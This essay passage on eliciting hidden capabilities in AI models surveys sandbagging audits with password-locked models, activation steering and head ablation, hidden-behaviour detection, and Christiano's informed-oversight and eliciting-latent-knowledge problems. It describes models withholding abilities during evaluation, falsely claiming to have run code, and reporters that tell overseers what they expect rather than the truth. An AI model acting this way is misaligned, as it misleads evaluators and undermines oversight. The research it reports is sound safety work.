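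None of this shows what happens when the tester fine-tunes a model that has nothing to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute ran a game in which one team prepared five models, two of which withheld abilities on some tasks, and another team had to work out which. The second team classified one of the five correctly without training the models, and two when it was allowed to fine-tune them.

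Fine-tuning was still the team's best method. A single demonstration from a stronger model restored the full performance of both withholding models, although the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the game. But fine-tuning also improved other models, including one that gained 10 points on a hard science test without having withheld anything. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the best score, which may have inflated small gains.

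The results for Oak, one of the withholding models, show why a large gain can be hard to interpret. Oak's password raised its score on a set of hacking puzzles by 13 points, but fine-tuning on one demonstration raised it by about 35. At most 13 of those 35 points can be ability that Oak was withholding, as measured by the password. The rest may be skill that Oak rarely showed even when unlocked, or the demonstration may have taught it something about how to tackle the puzzles. Comparison with a model that had never learned to solve such puzzles would have helped to tell which.

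Training on one tic-tac-toe demonstration was a clear case of teaching. Most of the models then scored close to 100%, but their opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way. The demonstration broke the no-supply condition because a model could win every game by copying its moves. Cedar, the other withholding model, gives better evidence of elicitation. It gained 41 points at tic-tac-toe after training on one science question, which contained no winning moves.

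But training on one task and testing on another has its own problems. A model that wasn't withholding anything gained 10 points on a reasoning test after seeing a coding demonstration, so a gain across tasks doesn't prove that a model was withholding an ability. Oak withheld its ability only on the hacking puzzles, and training it on other tasks didn't improve its score on the puzzles. Training data that is further from the test is less likely to supply the answer, but also less likely to reveal an ability the model has.

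### Changing internal states instead of fine-tuning

Several teams in 2026 tried to avoid the problem by leaving the parameters alone. Le and colleagues record a model's internal states while it answers honestly and while it withholds. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v. They then run the model in its withholding condition and change each internal state h at a few chosen layers:

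h → h − (hᵀv)v + t*v

The term hᵀv measures how far the state lies along v. The formula replaces that value with t*, its average over the honest runs, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

The value of t* is the same for every question, so the change can't give the model any information about which answer is right. It therefore separates elicitation from teaching much better than fine-tuning does. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the change recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between withheld and honest performance on multiple-choice questions, and matched fine-tuning on every model. Changing the states along a random direction recovered nothing. A direction found with school science questions also brought out withheld knowledge about hazardous topics, which those questions could hardly have supplied.

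Le and colleagues think Hofstätter and colleagues found that adjusting internal states failed because the adjustments didn't go far enough. In one small model, the states were at −28 along v when the model was withholding and at +68 when it was honest. Accuracy stayed low until the states had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero to switch off withholding recovered only 26% of the accuracy gap.

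They also tested their method on models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It closed 99% and 94% of the gap in two versions of Mistral, but only 44% in Google's Gemma. So the original verdict on changing internal states was too pessimistic, though it still doesn't match fine-tuning in every model.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) found that changing a single layer can restore withheld performance. The change has to come after the model has detected that it should withhold and before it has computed its answer. This worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%, but failed at every layer on models whose withholding was spread across many layers. For these models, Tan and colleagues stored the password's internal traces and inserted them into runs without the password. This restored full performance,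 and the exact content of the password mattered surprisingly little.

| Models | Task | Result of changing internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models (Le and colleagues) | Multiple choice | 94% to 101% of the gap recovered |
| Three models released by Hofstätter and colleagues | Multiple choice | 99%, 94% and 44% recovered |
| Three models specialized in code (Le and colleagues) | Writing code | Ability recovered |
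| One general reasoning model (Le and colleagues) | Writing code | Fragile, with less fluent output |
| Models with withholding spread over many layers (Tan and colleagues) | Multiple choice | Single-layer change failed; inserting the password's traces worked |

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, switched off attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. They first measured which heads tend to be active together when a model was instructed to answer correctly, and again when it had an incentive to answer wrongly. They then switched off the small share of heads whose links to their usual group had weakened most. In all four models tested, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of random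 heads, even when the random heads came from the same layers or had as many links. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly.

Switching off heads can't add facts, so there is little risk of teaching the model the answers. But a model that deliberately picks wrong answers can score close to zero, and any damage that makes it guess instead will raise its score to about 25% on four-option questions. The random controls show that ordinary damage doesn't explain the whole gain. Switching off the chosen heads may still be unusually effective at turning deliberate mistakes into guesses, so recovery well above the guessing rate is more convincing evidence.

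### From deliberate withholding to ordinary omissions

The hospital's model didn't use the note, but as far as we know it wasn't withholding anything. Success with password-locked models carries over to such a case only if ordinary omissions resemble deliberate withholding, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

A password-locked model may contain a simple switch, whereas an ordinary model might neglect a note for many reasons that vary from record to record. Researchers had also usually trained the locked models to do the task well, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to bring out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* raises both points and also tests whether it matters when a model learns to withhold an ability. Most of its models learned to do so only during fine-tuning. In a toy experiment, small models that had withheld from the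 start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. That difference is modest, but these models also had a switch.

Another problem is that most of the 2026 methods for changing internal states need examples of the model doing the task properly. With a password-locked model, the tester can get these by entering the password. In the allergy trial, she could prompt the model to "check the notes for drug reactions" and record its internal states, but if that prompt works, it already shows that the model could use the notes. She also can't reuse a direction from another case. Le and colleagues found that the direction for withholding when instructed was nearly unrelated to the direction for withholding learned through fine-tuning, and neither worked in place of the other.

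*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about behavior that nobody installed. The method trains a model on examples of a behavior but lets only some of the trainable parameters change. The idea is that changing a few parameters may be enough to bring out a behavior the model already has, but not enough to teach it a new one.

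The researchers first tried this on five models with installed behaviors, such as leaving out obvious dangers when giving advice. The behaviors appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. Each model had a control without the behavior, and the researchers couldn't tell the two apart using ten kinds of prompt-based attack. They then trained all ten models on 450 blatant examples of the behavior. When 5% of the parameters could change, each model with a hidden behavior picked it up more strongly than its control. When far fewer could change, neither learned anything. When too many could change, the gap closed because the control could learn the behavior as well. A tester who uses only full fine-tuning can therefore miss the difference between elicitation and teaching.

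Kane and colleagues then turned to behaviors that had arisen without anyone intending them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code that it can't have run. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. They trained the model on each of the three behaviors using a small add-on, letting only 5% of the add-on's parameters change. False claims about code reached 64% of the level they reached when all of the add-on's parameters could change, while the other two behaviors reached 0%. In a second case, Google's Gemma 3, which was already known to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so with fewer parameters than two other models needed.

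These results suggest that the difference between eliciting and teaching also exists outside cases constructed in the laboratory, but they don't yet provide a dependable test. Ordinary safety training may make a model resist angry outbursts and drug recommendations, so these behaviors could be harder to learn because of that resistance rather than because they were absent. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often the method gives false positives or false negatives. Finally, they studied tendencies, whereas using an allergy note takes both a tendency to check the notes and the knowledge to interpret them. A method that detects the tendency may not detect the knowledge.

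Very small changes sometimes correct ordinary omissions. In the RxEval follow-up, repeating the allergy list was usually enough, without any training. A tester who suspects such an omission should therefore start with changes that can teach the model little, such as adding a general instruction or reordering the record. If those fail and she has to fine-tune, she should keep the disputed fact out of the training data, give a comparison model the same training, and report how much data and how many parameters the fine-tuning used.

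## When the variant exists but is costly or hard to find

In the allergy trial, the tester added "check the notes for drug reactions" to the prompt, and the resulting variant used the notes. That change takes about 80 bits to describe, and anyone who suspected what was wrong might think of it within minutes. Other 80-bit changes would take millions of years to find. The variant test as stated so far limits the size of a change but not how hard it is to find, so it can give a positive result because of a variant that nobody could ever produce.

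### A key that is close but out of reach

Suppose a hospital has encrypted its archive of old notes with a random key, and the program that controls access to the archive stores only a hash of the key, which is a string that a one-way function computes from it. Computing the hash takes almost no time, but nobody knows a faster way to recover the key from the hash than guessing. When a doctor types in a key, the program hashes it and decrypts the notes if the result matches the stored hash. If no doctor is there, the program can't read the note about a patient's penicillin reaction, but could it have used the key?

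A variant that uses the key is very close to the original. If the program has an 80-bit slot of memory filled with zeros, writing the key there changes 40 bits on average. But someone who doesn't know the key has to guess keys one at a time and hash each guess. At a billion guesses a second, the average search for a k-bit key takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ / 10⁹ seconds.

| Key length | Bits changed, on average | Average search on one machine | Average search on a million machines |
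|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 20 | 9 minutes | Under a millisecond |
| 60 bits | 30 | 18 years | 10 minutes |
| 80 bits | 40 | 19 million years | 19 years |

Going from 40 bits to 80 doubles the size of the change and multiplies the computation needed to find it by about a trillion. Training wouldn't help either, because a key with one wrong bit produces a hash that looks as wrong as any other wrong key's, so small adjustments never improve the score.

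The written-in key clearly meets three of the four conditions of the variant test: the change is small, the variant uses the key, and it needs no extra computing. Whether the change supplied the key depends on how we measure information. If the hash is 256 bits long, almost certainly only one 80-bit key matches it, so in Shannon's sense the program already had all the information in the key. But a reader with limited computing power couldn't recover the key from the hash, and for that reader the change supplied all of it. A tester could avoid this dispute by adding a guessing loop instead of the key. The loop takes a few lines of code and contains nothing about this particular key, but it breaks the resource condition unless the program already had time to run it.

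On the Shannon reading, the program could have used a key of any length, which is hard to believe at 80 bits. We can add a fifth condition to deal with this:

Cost(S′ | K₀) ≤ c

Here K₀ is what the searcher knows at the start, and c is the limit on the resources the searcher may use to find the variant S′. If c is one hour on one machine, the program could have used a 40-bit key but not an 80-bit key. If c is fifty years on a million machines, it could have used either. K₀ also matters, because an administrator who has the key written down can produce the variant in seconds.

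### Christiano's oracle model

An overseer can face the same kind of search. Christiano described a toy model of the informed oversight problem in which the overseer B can't feasibly work out from an answer how the agent A produced it. The model uses an oracle, a function that anyone can query, one input at a time, but nobody can look inside. The difficulty of a task is therefore measured by the number of queries it takes.

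For example, suppose the oracle f turns each 80-bit string into a random 160-bit string. A must output a 160-bit string, which it can either make up or produce by picking an input x and outputting f(x), which we treat as a disguised copy of x. Copying takes A one query. B sees only the output y and must determine whether any x gives f(x) = y. This question has a definite answer, since only about one 160-bit string in 2⁸⁰ is a copy, and A has the answer because it chose x. If A makes a thousand queries and B makes a million times as many, B's chance of finding x is about one in 10¹⁵.

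A variant of A that prints x next to y would solve the problem. The change is tiny and gives A no new information, because A already had x, so A could have taken the copying into account. A programmer can make the change in a minute if A is an ordinary program. If A is a neural network, B has to produce the change through training, but when A prints only y, B can't tell a copy from an original and has no basis for scoring the copy lower.

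*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a modified reward in response to this model. Under certain assumptions, it lowers the expected value of cheating. A rare check can have this effect if the penalty is large enough. In the plagiarism example, the invented rewards are 0.6 for an honest story and 0.9 for an undetected copy. If B compares each story with one source picked at random from a million, it catches a copy once in a million times, so copying has a lower expected reward than honest writing when the penalty exceeds about 300,000.

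This works for an agent that understands the reward rule and maximizes its expected reward, but less well for a system that learns only from the rewards it receives. If the system copies 100,000 stories, B has about a 90% chance of never catching one, so the penalty probably never affects training. With 2⁸⁰ possible sources, the penalty would have to be about 4 × 10²³ and would practically never occur.

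### Eliciting latent knowledge

In the hash example, a searcher who reaches the right variant recognizes it at once because the guess matches. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where training easily reaches a variant with a perfect score, but nobody can tell whether it is the right one.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that protects a diamond in a vault, operating the machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show. People then choose plans whose predicted footage looks good. But some plans would let a robber replace the diamond with a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. The footage would still look good, but to predict it correctly, the predictor would probably have to represent the theft somewhere in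 its internal states.

The people in charge would like a variant that answers the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can attach a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation. They train it on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

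- A direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator takes the predicted footage and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

In the easy cases, people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ when a theft leaves no visible trace, which is when the answer matters most. Like the evaluation simulator in the weather example, the human simulator scores better than the other reporter if the people who label the training cases make mistakes.

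A tester who ended up with a human simulator could be misled by both its correct and incorrect answers. In easy cases, the simulator would answer correctly by imitating a human viewer, which would look like evidence that the predictor can report what it knows. If the simulator gave a wrong answer about a hidden theft, that would look like evidence that the predictor didn't know about the theft, even though a direct translator attached to the same predictor would have reported it.

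Better training data could separate the two. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, but training could instead produce one that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred. Even this reporter would fail on some secrets. For example, if the operator encrypted a text, an equally clever observer would need exponentially long to recover it. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the direct translator might fail on encrypted text as well, in which case encryption wouldn't help to choose between the two.

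They also consider penalizing features that a human simulator is likely to have. For each penalty, they look for a case where it would favor the wrong reporter.

| What the training penalizes | Why this might favor the direct translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translating takes definitions of human concepts but not a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is huge and its concepts are unlike ours, translating can be more complex than simulating a person |
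| Computing time | The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done | If the training cases need little inference, simulating a person has a fixed cost, which a large predictor can make cheaper than translating |
| Reliance on late stages of the prediction | The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, before it has worked out the footage | A reporter can answer even earlier if it can already tell that people will believe the diamond is safe |
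| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits only the predictor it belongs to | A simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers with any other |

They are most hopeful about computing time, since they can't rule out a set of training cases that would give the translator a lasting advantage.

These failures are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they don't show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues want methods that will still work on much more capable systems, so they reject a method as soon as they can construct one coherent case in which it fails, even an unlikely one. Probes could often read the correct answer from the models trained to make errors for "Bob", but researchers had installed those errors and could check every answer.

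Their standard for saying that a model knows better is also strict, which makes the positive cases more convincing. The model must understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong. They think the last condition is most likely to hold when the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but denies that the event happened.

### Practical obstacles

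A tester may be able to recognize the right variant but not produce it. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the auditors could fine-tune models on up to sixteen demonstrations from a stronger model. Training the models to stop refusing requests instead didn't bring out their hidden abilities. All the tasks had clear right answers, so the results don't cover open-ended work such as planning a research program. People may disagree about what counts as a good demonstration of such work, and no stronger model exists to provide one for the most capable model.

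A tester without demonstrations can reward good answers instead, but training stalls if good answers are too rare. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and makes sixteen attempts per problem. It will fail every attempt on about 92% of such problems (0.995¹⁶), leaving no success to reinforce. Partial credit can get training started if some wrong answers are closer than others, but it can't help with the hash, because every wrong key is equally wrong.

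When training fails, the tester also has to ask whether she chose the wrong settings. At an invented price of $5,000 per run, trying 36 combinations would cost $180,000. Staff time is limited too. Taylor and colleagues gave the auditors 160 person-hours for the phase without training and 80 for the phase with it, and note that a team can try only so many methods and settings in that time. Sometimes the only known way to reach a variant may be to repeat much of the original training, even if the resulting parameters are close to the old ones. Few testers could afford that with a large model.

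A system's own behavior during training can also spoil the test, if it affects which of its outputs the training rewards.

### What 300 failures support

A tester who finds nothing can still put a number on the failure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

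If the true success rate were above about 1%, a run of 300 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. After such a run, statisticians say that the success rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. If it has occurred in none of n patients, and n is above 30, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

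The limit applies only to the process that produced the attempts. If the tester ran one prompt with 300 different seeds, it applies to that prompt on that task. If she had a program write 300 prompts and ran each once, it applies to the average success rate of that program's prompts. It doesn't apply to prompts written by a person who understands the problem. Thirty prompts with ten runs each don't count as 300 independent attempts at finding a good prompt, because the ten runs of a bad prompt mostly fail together.

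The hash example shows that such a failure is weak evidence that no variant exists. A tester who guesses 300 random 40-bit keys has about one chance in 3.7 billion of hitting the right one. When she fails, the 1% limit will be correct, but a working key still exists, and a systematic search would find it in minutes.

Even a correct limit of 1% offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If the true rate were 1%, a person who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show that 10,000 attempts with the same method would have at most a 5% chance of any success, the tester would need a limit of about 0.0005%. By the same rule, that takes almost 600,000 failures in a row.

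### Making the cost part of the verdict

Cryptographers have long defined what a machine knows partly by how hard it is to extract. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) consider a machine that tries to convince a checker that it has the solution to a hard puzzle, such as a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a long list of conditions. In their definition, the machine knows a solution if it "can be modified" to output one. This is close to the variant test, but they count only modifications that an efficient algorithm can carry out by running the machine and using its replies. This algorithm is called a knowledge extractor, and according to *Classical proofs of quantum knowledge* (2020), cryptography generally defines machine knowledge this way.

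Bellare and Goldreich require the extractor to always succeed, but allow it more steps on average when the machine is less likely to convince the checker. If one machine convinces the checker every time and another only once in a thousand attempts, the extractor gets roughly a thousand times as many steps for the second. Earlier definitions required little or nothing of the extractor when the machine's chance of convincing the checker was too small, so they couldn't support some of the security claims that other researchers based on them.

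To test what information a program had, a tester has to set the extractor's time limit well below the time needed to find that information without the program. An extractor with an hour could find the hospital's 40-bit key from the hash alone, without running the program, so its success would not show that the program had the key. For the 40-bit key, the limit has to be well below nine minutes. With such a limit, the hash-only program fails the test at both key lengths.

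Another program might store the key in scrambled form, so that one of 1,024 short codes unscrambles it. A searcher who tries the codes and checks each result against the hash needs 512 guesses on average, which take half a microsecond. This program passes with almost any limit, even if its key is 80 bits long.

The one-hour limit is still the right one if the hospital instead wants to know whether a thief who copies the hash-only program could open the archive, because then it doesn't matter whether the program or the thief's own computer does the work.

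Theory can't supply the exact number. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. That definition doesn't help with a key of fixed length, because the size of the problem never grows. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) raises the same difficulty about chess. Perfect play on an ordinary board might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is a constant, so it counts as efficient by this definition. Anyone judging a particular system therefore has to set a budget in hours or dollars.

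### Algorithmic knowledge

*Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) builds computing limits into the definition of knowledge. In the usual logical account, an agent knows a fact if that fact is true in every situation that fits the agent's information. On that account, anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic also knows the prime factors of every number. The paper keeps this notion as implicit knowledge and adds explicit knowledge, which depends on an algorithm that the agent has.

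They split an agent's state into an algorithm A and data ℓ. The algorithm takes a question and the data, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", where "?" means that it can't tell whether the agent knows the fact. The agent explicitly knows φ if

A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

An algorithm can return "Yes" when it shouldn't, so this is strictly a definition of belief. An algorithm is called sound if every definite answer it gives is correct, a condition *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* also uses. An algorithm that always returns "?" is therefore sound but useless.

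For any yes-or-no question, either a program that always answers "Yes" or one that always answers "No" will be right. An agent that can run both still doesn't know the answer, because it doesn't know which one to run. Halpern and colleagues therefore require the algorithm to be part of the agent's current state. For the same reason, the existence of a nearby variant with the right output proves little by itself. The variant test's use condition partly addresses this problem.

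Halpern and colleagues apply their definition to encrypted messages, and it also applies directly to the hash. The hospital's program implicitly knows the key, because only one key fits its data, but doesn't explicitly know it, because its algorithm only checks keys that doctors type in. If somebody writes the key into the program's memory, we can describe the change as new data or as part of a new decryption algorithm. Halpern and colleagues accept both descriptions and say the choice depends on the application.

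The definition also depends on the question. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* discusses an example from Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but can't easily find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers contain the same information. Similarly, the program can quickly check whether a given key is right but can't produce the right key, so it "knows the key" for the first task but not for the second.

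*Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) uses algorithmic knowledge to describe attackers. A standard attacker can combine messages, replay them, and decrypt them with keys it has, but can't break a code. If a careless sender transmits its own key one bit at a time, this attacker sees every bit but doesn't count as knowing the key, because its algorithm never puts the bits together. It would count as knowing the key if its algorithm recognized what the sender was doing. Other attackers in the framework can guess keys. An attacker with the hospital's hash and time for 2⁴⁰ guesses explicitly knows a 40-bit key but has almost no chance of knowing an 80-bit one.

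Algorithmic knowledge handles the hash better than distance does, but it describes what a system does with its current algorithm. It puts the allergy model that ignored the notes in the same class as the hash-only program because both failed to draw the right conclusion from their data, even though one added sentence was enough to change that for the allergy model. To separate them, we would have to say which other algorithms each system could easily have run, which again requires choosing variants and setting a limit on the effort they may take.

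### Looking inside the system

A tester who can read a system's memory doesn't always have to search for a variant. The hash-only program and one that stores the key itself both accept the right key and reject all others, so no test of which keys they accept can tell them apart. But if each program has a megabyte of memory, an 80-bit key could start at about 8 million positions, and the tester can hash the string at every one of them in about 8 milliseconds. If none matches the stored hash, the program doesn't contain the key in plain form. This method works for a key of any length and doesn't require reversing the hash.

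This check would miss the scrambled key. To find it, the tester would have to notice the unscrambling code and understand what it does. That is usually feasible in a short program but much harder in a neural network with billions of parameters, where nobody has a list of the forms a stored fact can take.

The Alignment Research Center, which published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, has since moved in this direction. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out a plan to describe the algorithms inside a model while it is being trained. One optional part is a tool for checking whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". In the diamond example, this tool might show that the reporter's answers come from a model of the viewer's beliefs. The page describes what these components would achieve if they worked as hoped, so they don't yet give testers a method.

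### Who does the hard work?

Christiano had the same difficulty saying what it would take for an overseer to know everything a system knows. He called an overseer "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any simple enough computation, under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to that computation. "Better informed" means an observer would always side with the overseer. If the overseer puts the chance of a theft at 70% and the computation puts it at 20%, the observer also puts it at about 70%, whatever else they learn about the two sets of estimates. The definition therefore depends on what the observer already believes, which Christiano regarded as a defect.

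Christiano's definition needs the word "reasonable" because a loose enough interpretation can attribute any belief to anything. His guideline is that attributing the belief must not itself do the "hard work". He called this the least formal step in his definition.

Some philosophers argued that a waterfall could count as computing anything, even chess moves, given suitable labels for its states. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* replies that someone would have to encode a chess position as a state of the water and then read a good move out of the result. Any algorithm that could do this would almost certainly be working out the moves itself, and would play just as well without the waterfall. The paper proposes limiting such translations to a kind of computation too weak to solve the problem alone.

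We can test an ascription by checking how much harder the task becomes without the system. Finding an 80-bit key takes about 2⁷⁹ guesses with either the hash-only program or the hash alone, so the program contributes nothing beyond the hash. The same is true at 40 bits, even though the search takes only nine minutes. Under Christiano's guideline, the program therefore did not know the key at either length, whereas under the one-hour limit it counted as knowing the 40-bit key. The program with the scrambled key reduces the search from 2⁷⁹ guesses to 2⁹, so it is fair to say that this program had the key. In the oracle model, reading x from A's memory takes one step, compared with about 2⁷⁹ queries for someone who has only the output, so A knew that it was copying.

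The same comparison helps with the diamond. If we replace the predictor's internal states with only the predicted footage, a simple human simulator gives the same answers, so it was doing the inference itself. A direct translator does worse because it no longer has the states it was reading. But a reporter that uses the predictor's early states to predict what people will believe would also do worse, so passing this check doesn't prove that a reporter is honest.

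The guideline is hardest to apply when the system and the interpreter both do substantial work. Christiano's example is a computation that simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. Turning the atoms' positions into statements about Alice and Bob takes effort, but someone without the simulation couldn't make those statements. Christiano assumed that some reasonable procedure would ascribe beliefs about the two people to the computation. It is still a matter of judgment how much effort such a procedure can spend before it, rather than the computation, counts as doing the hard work.
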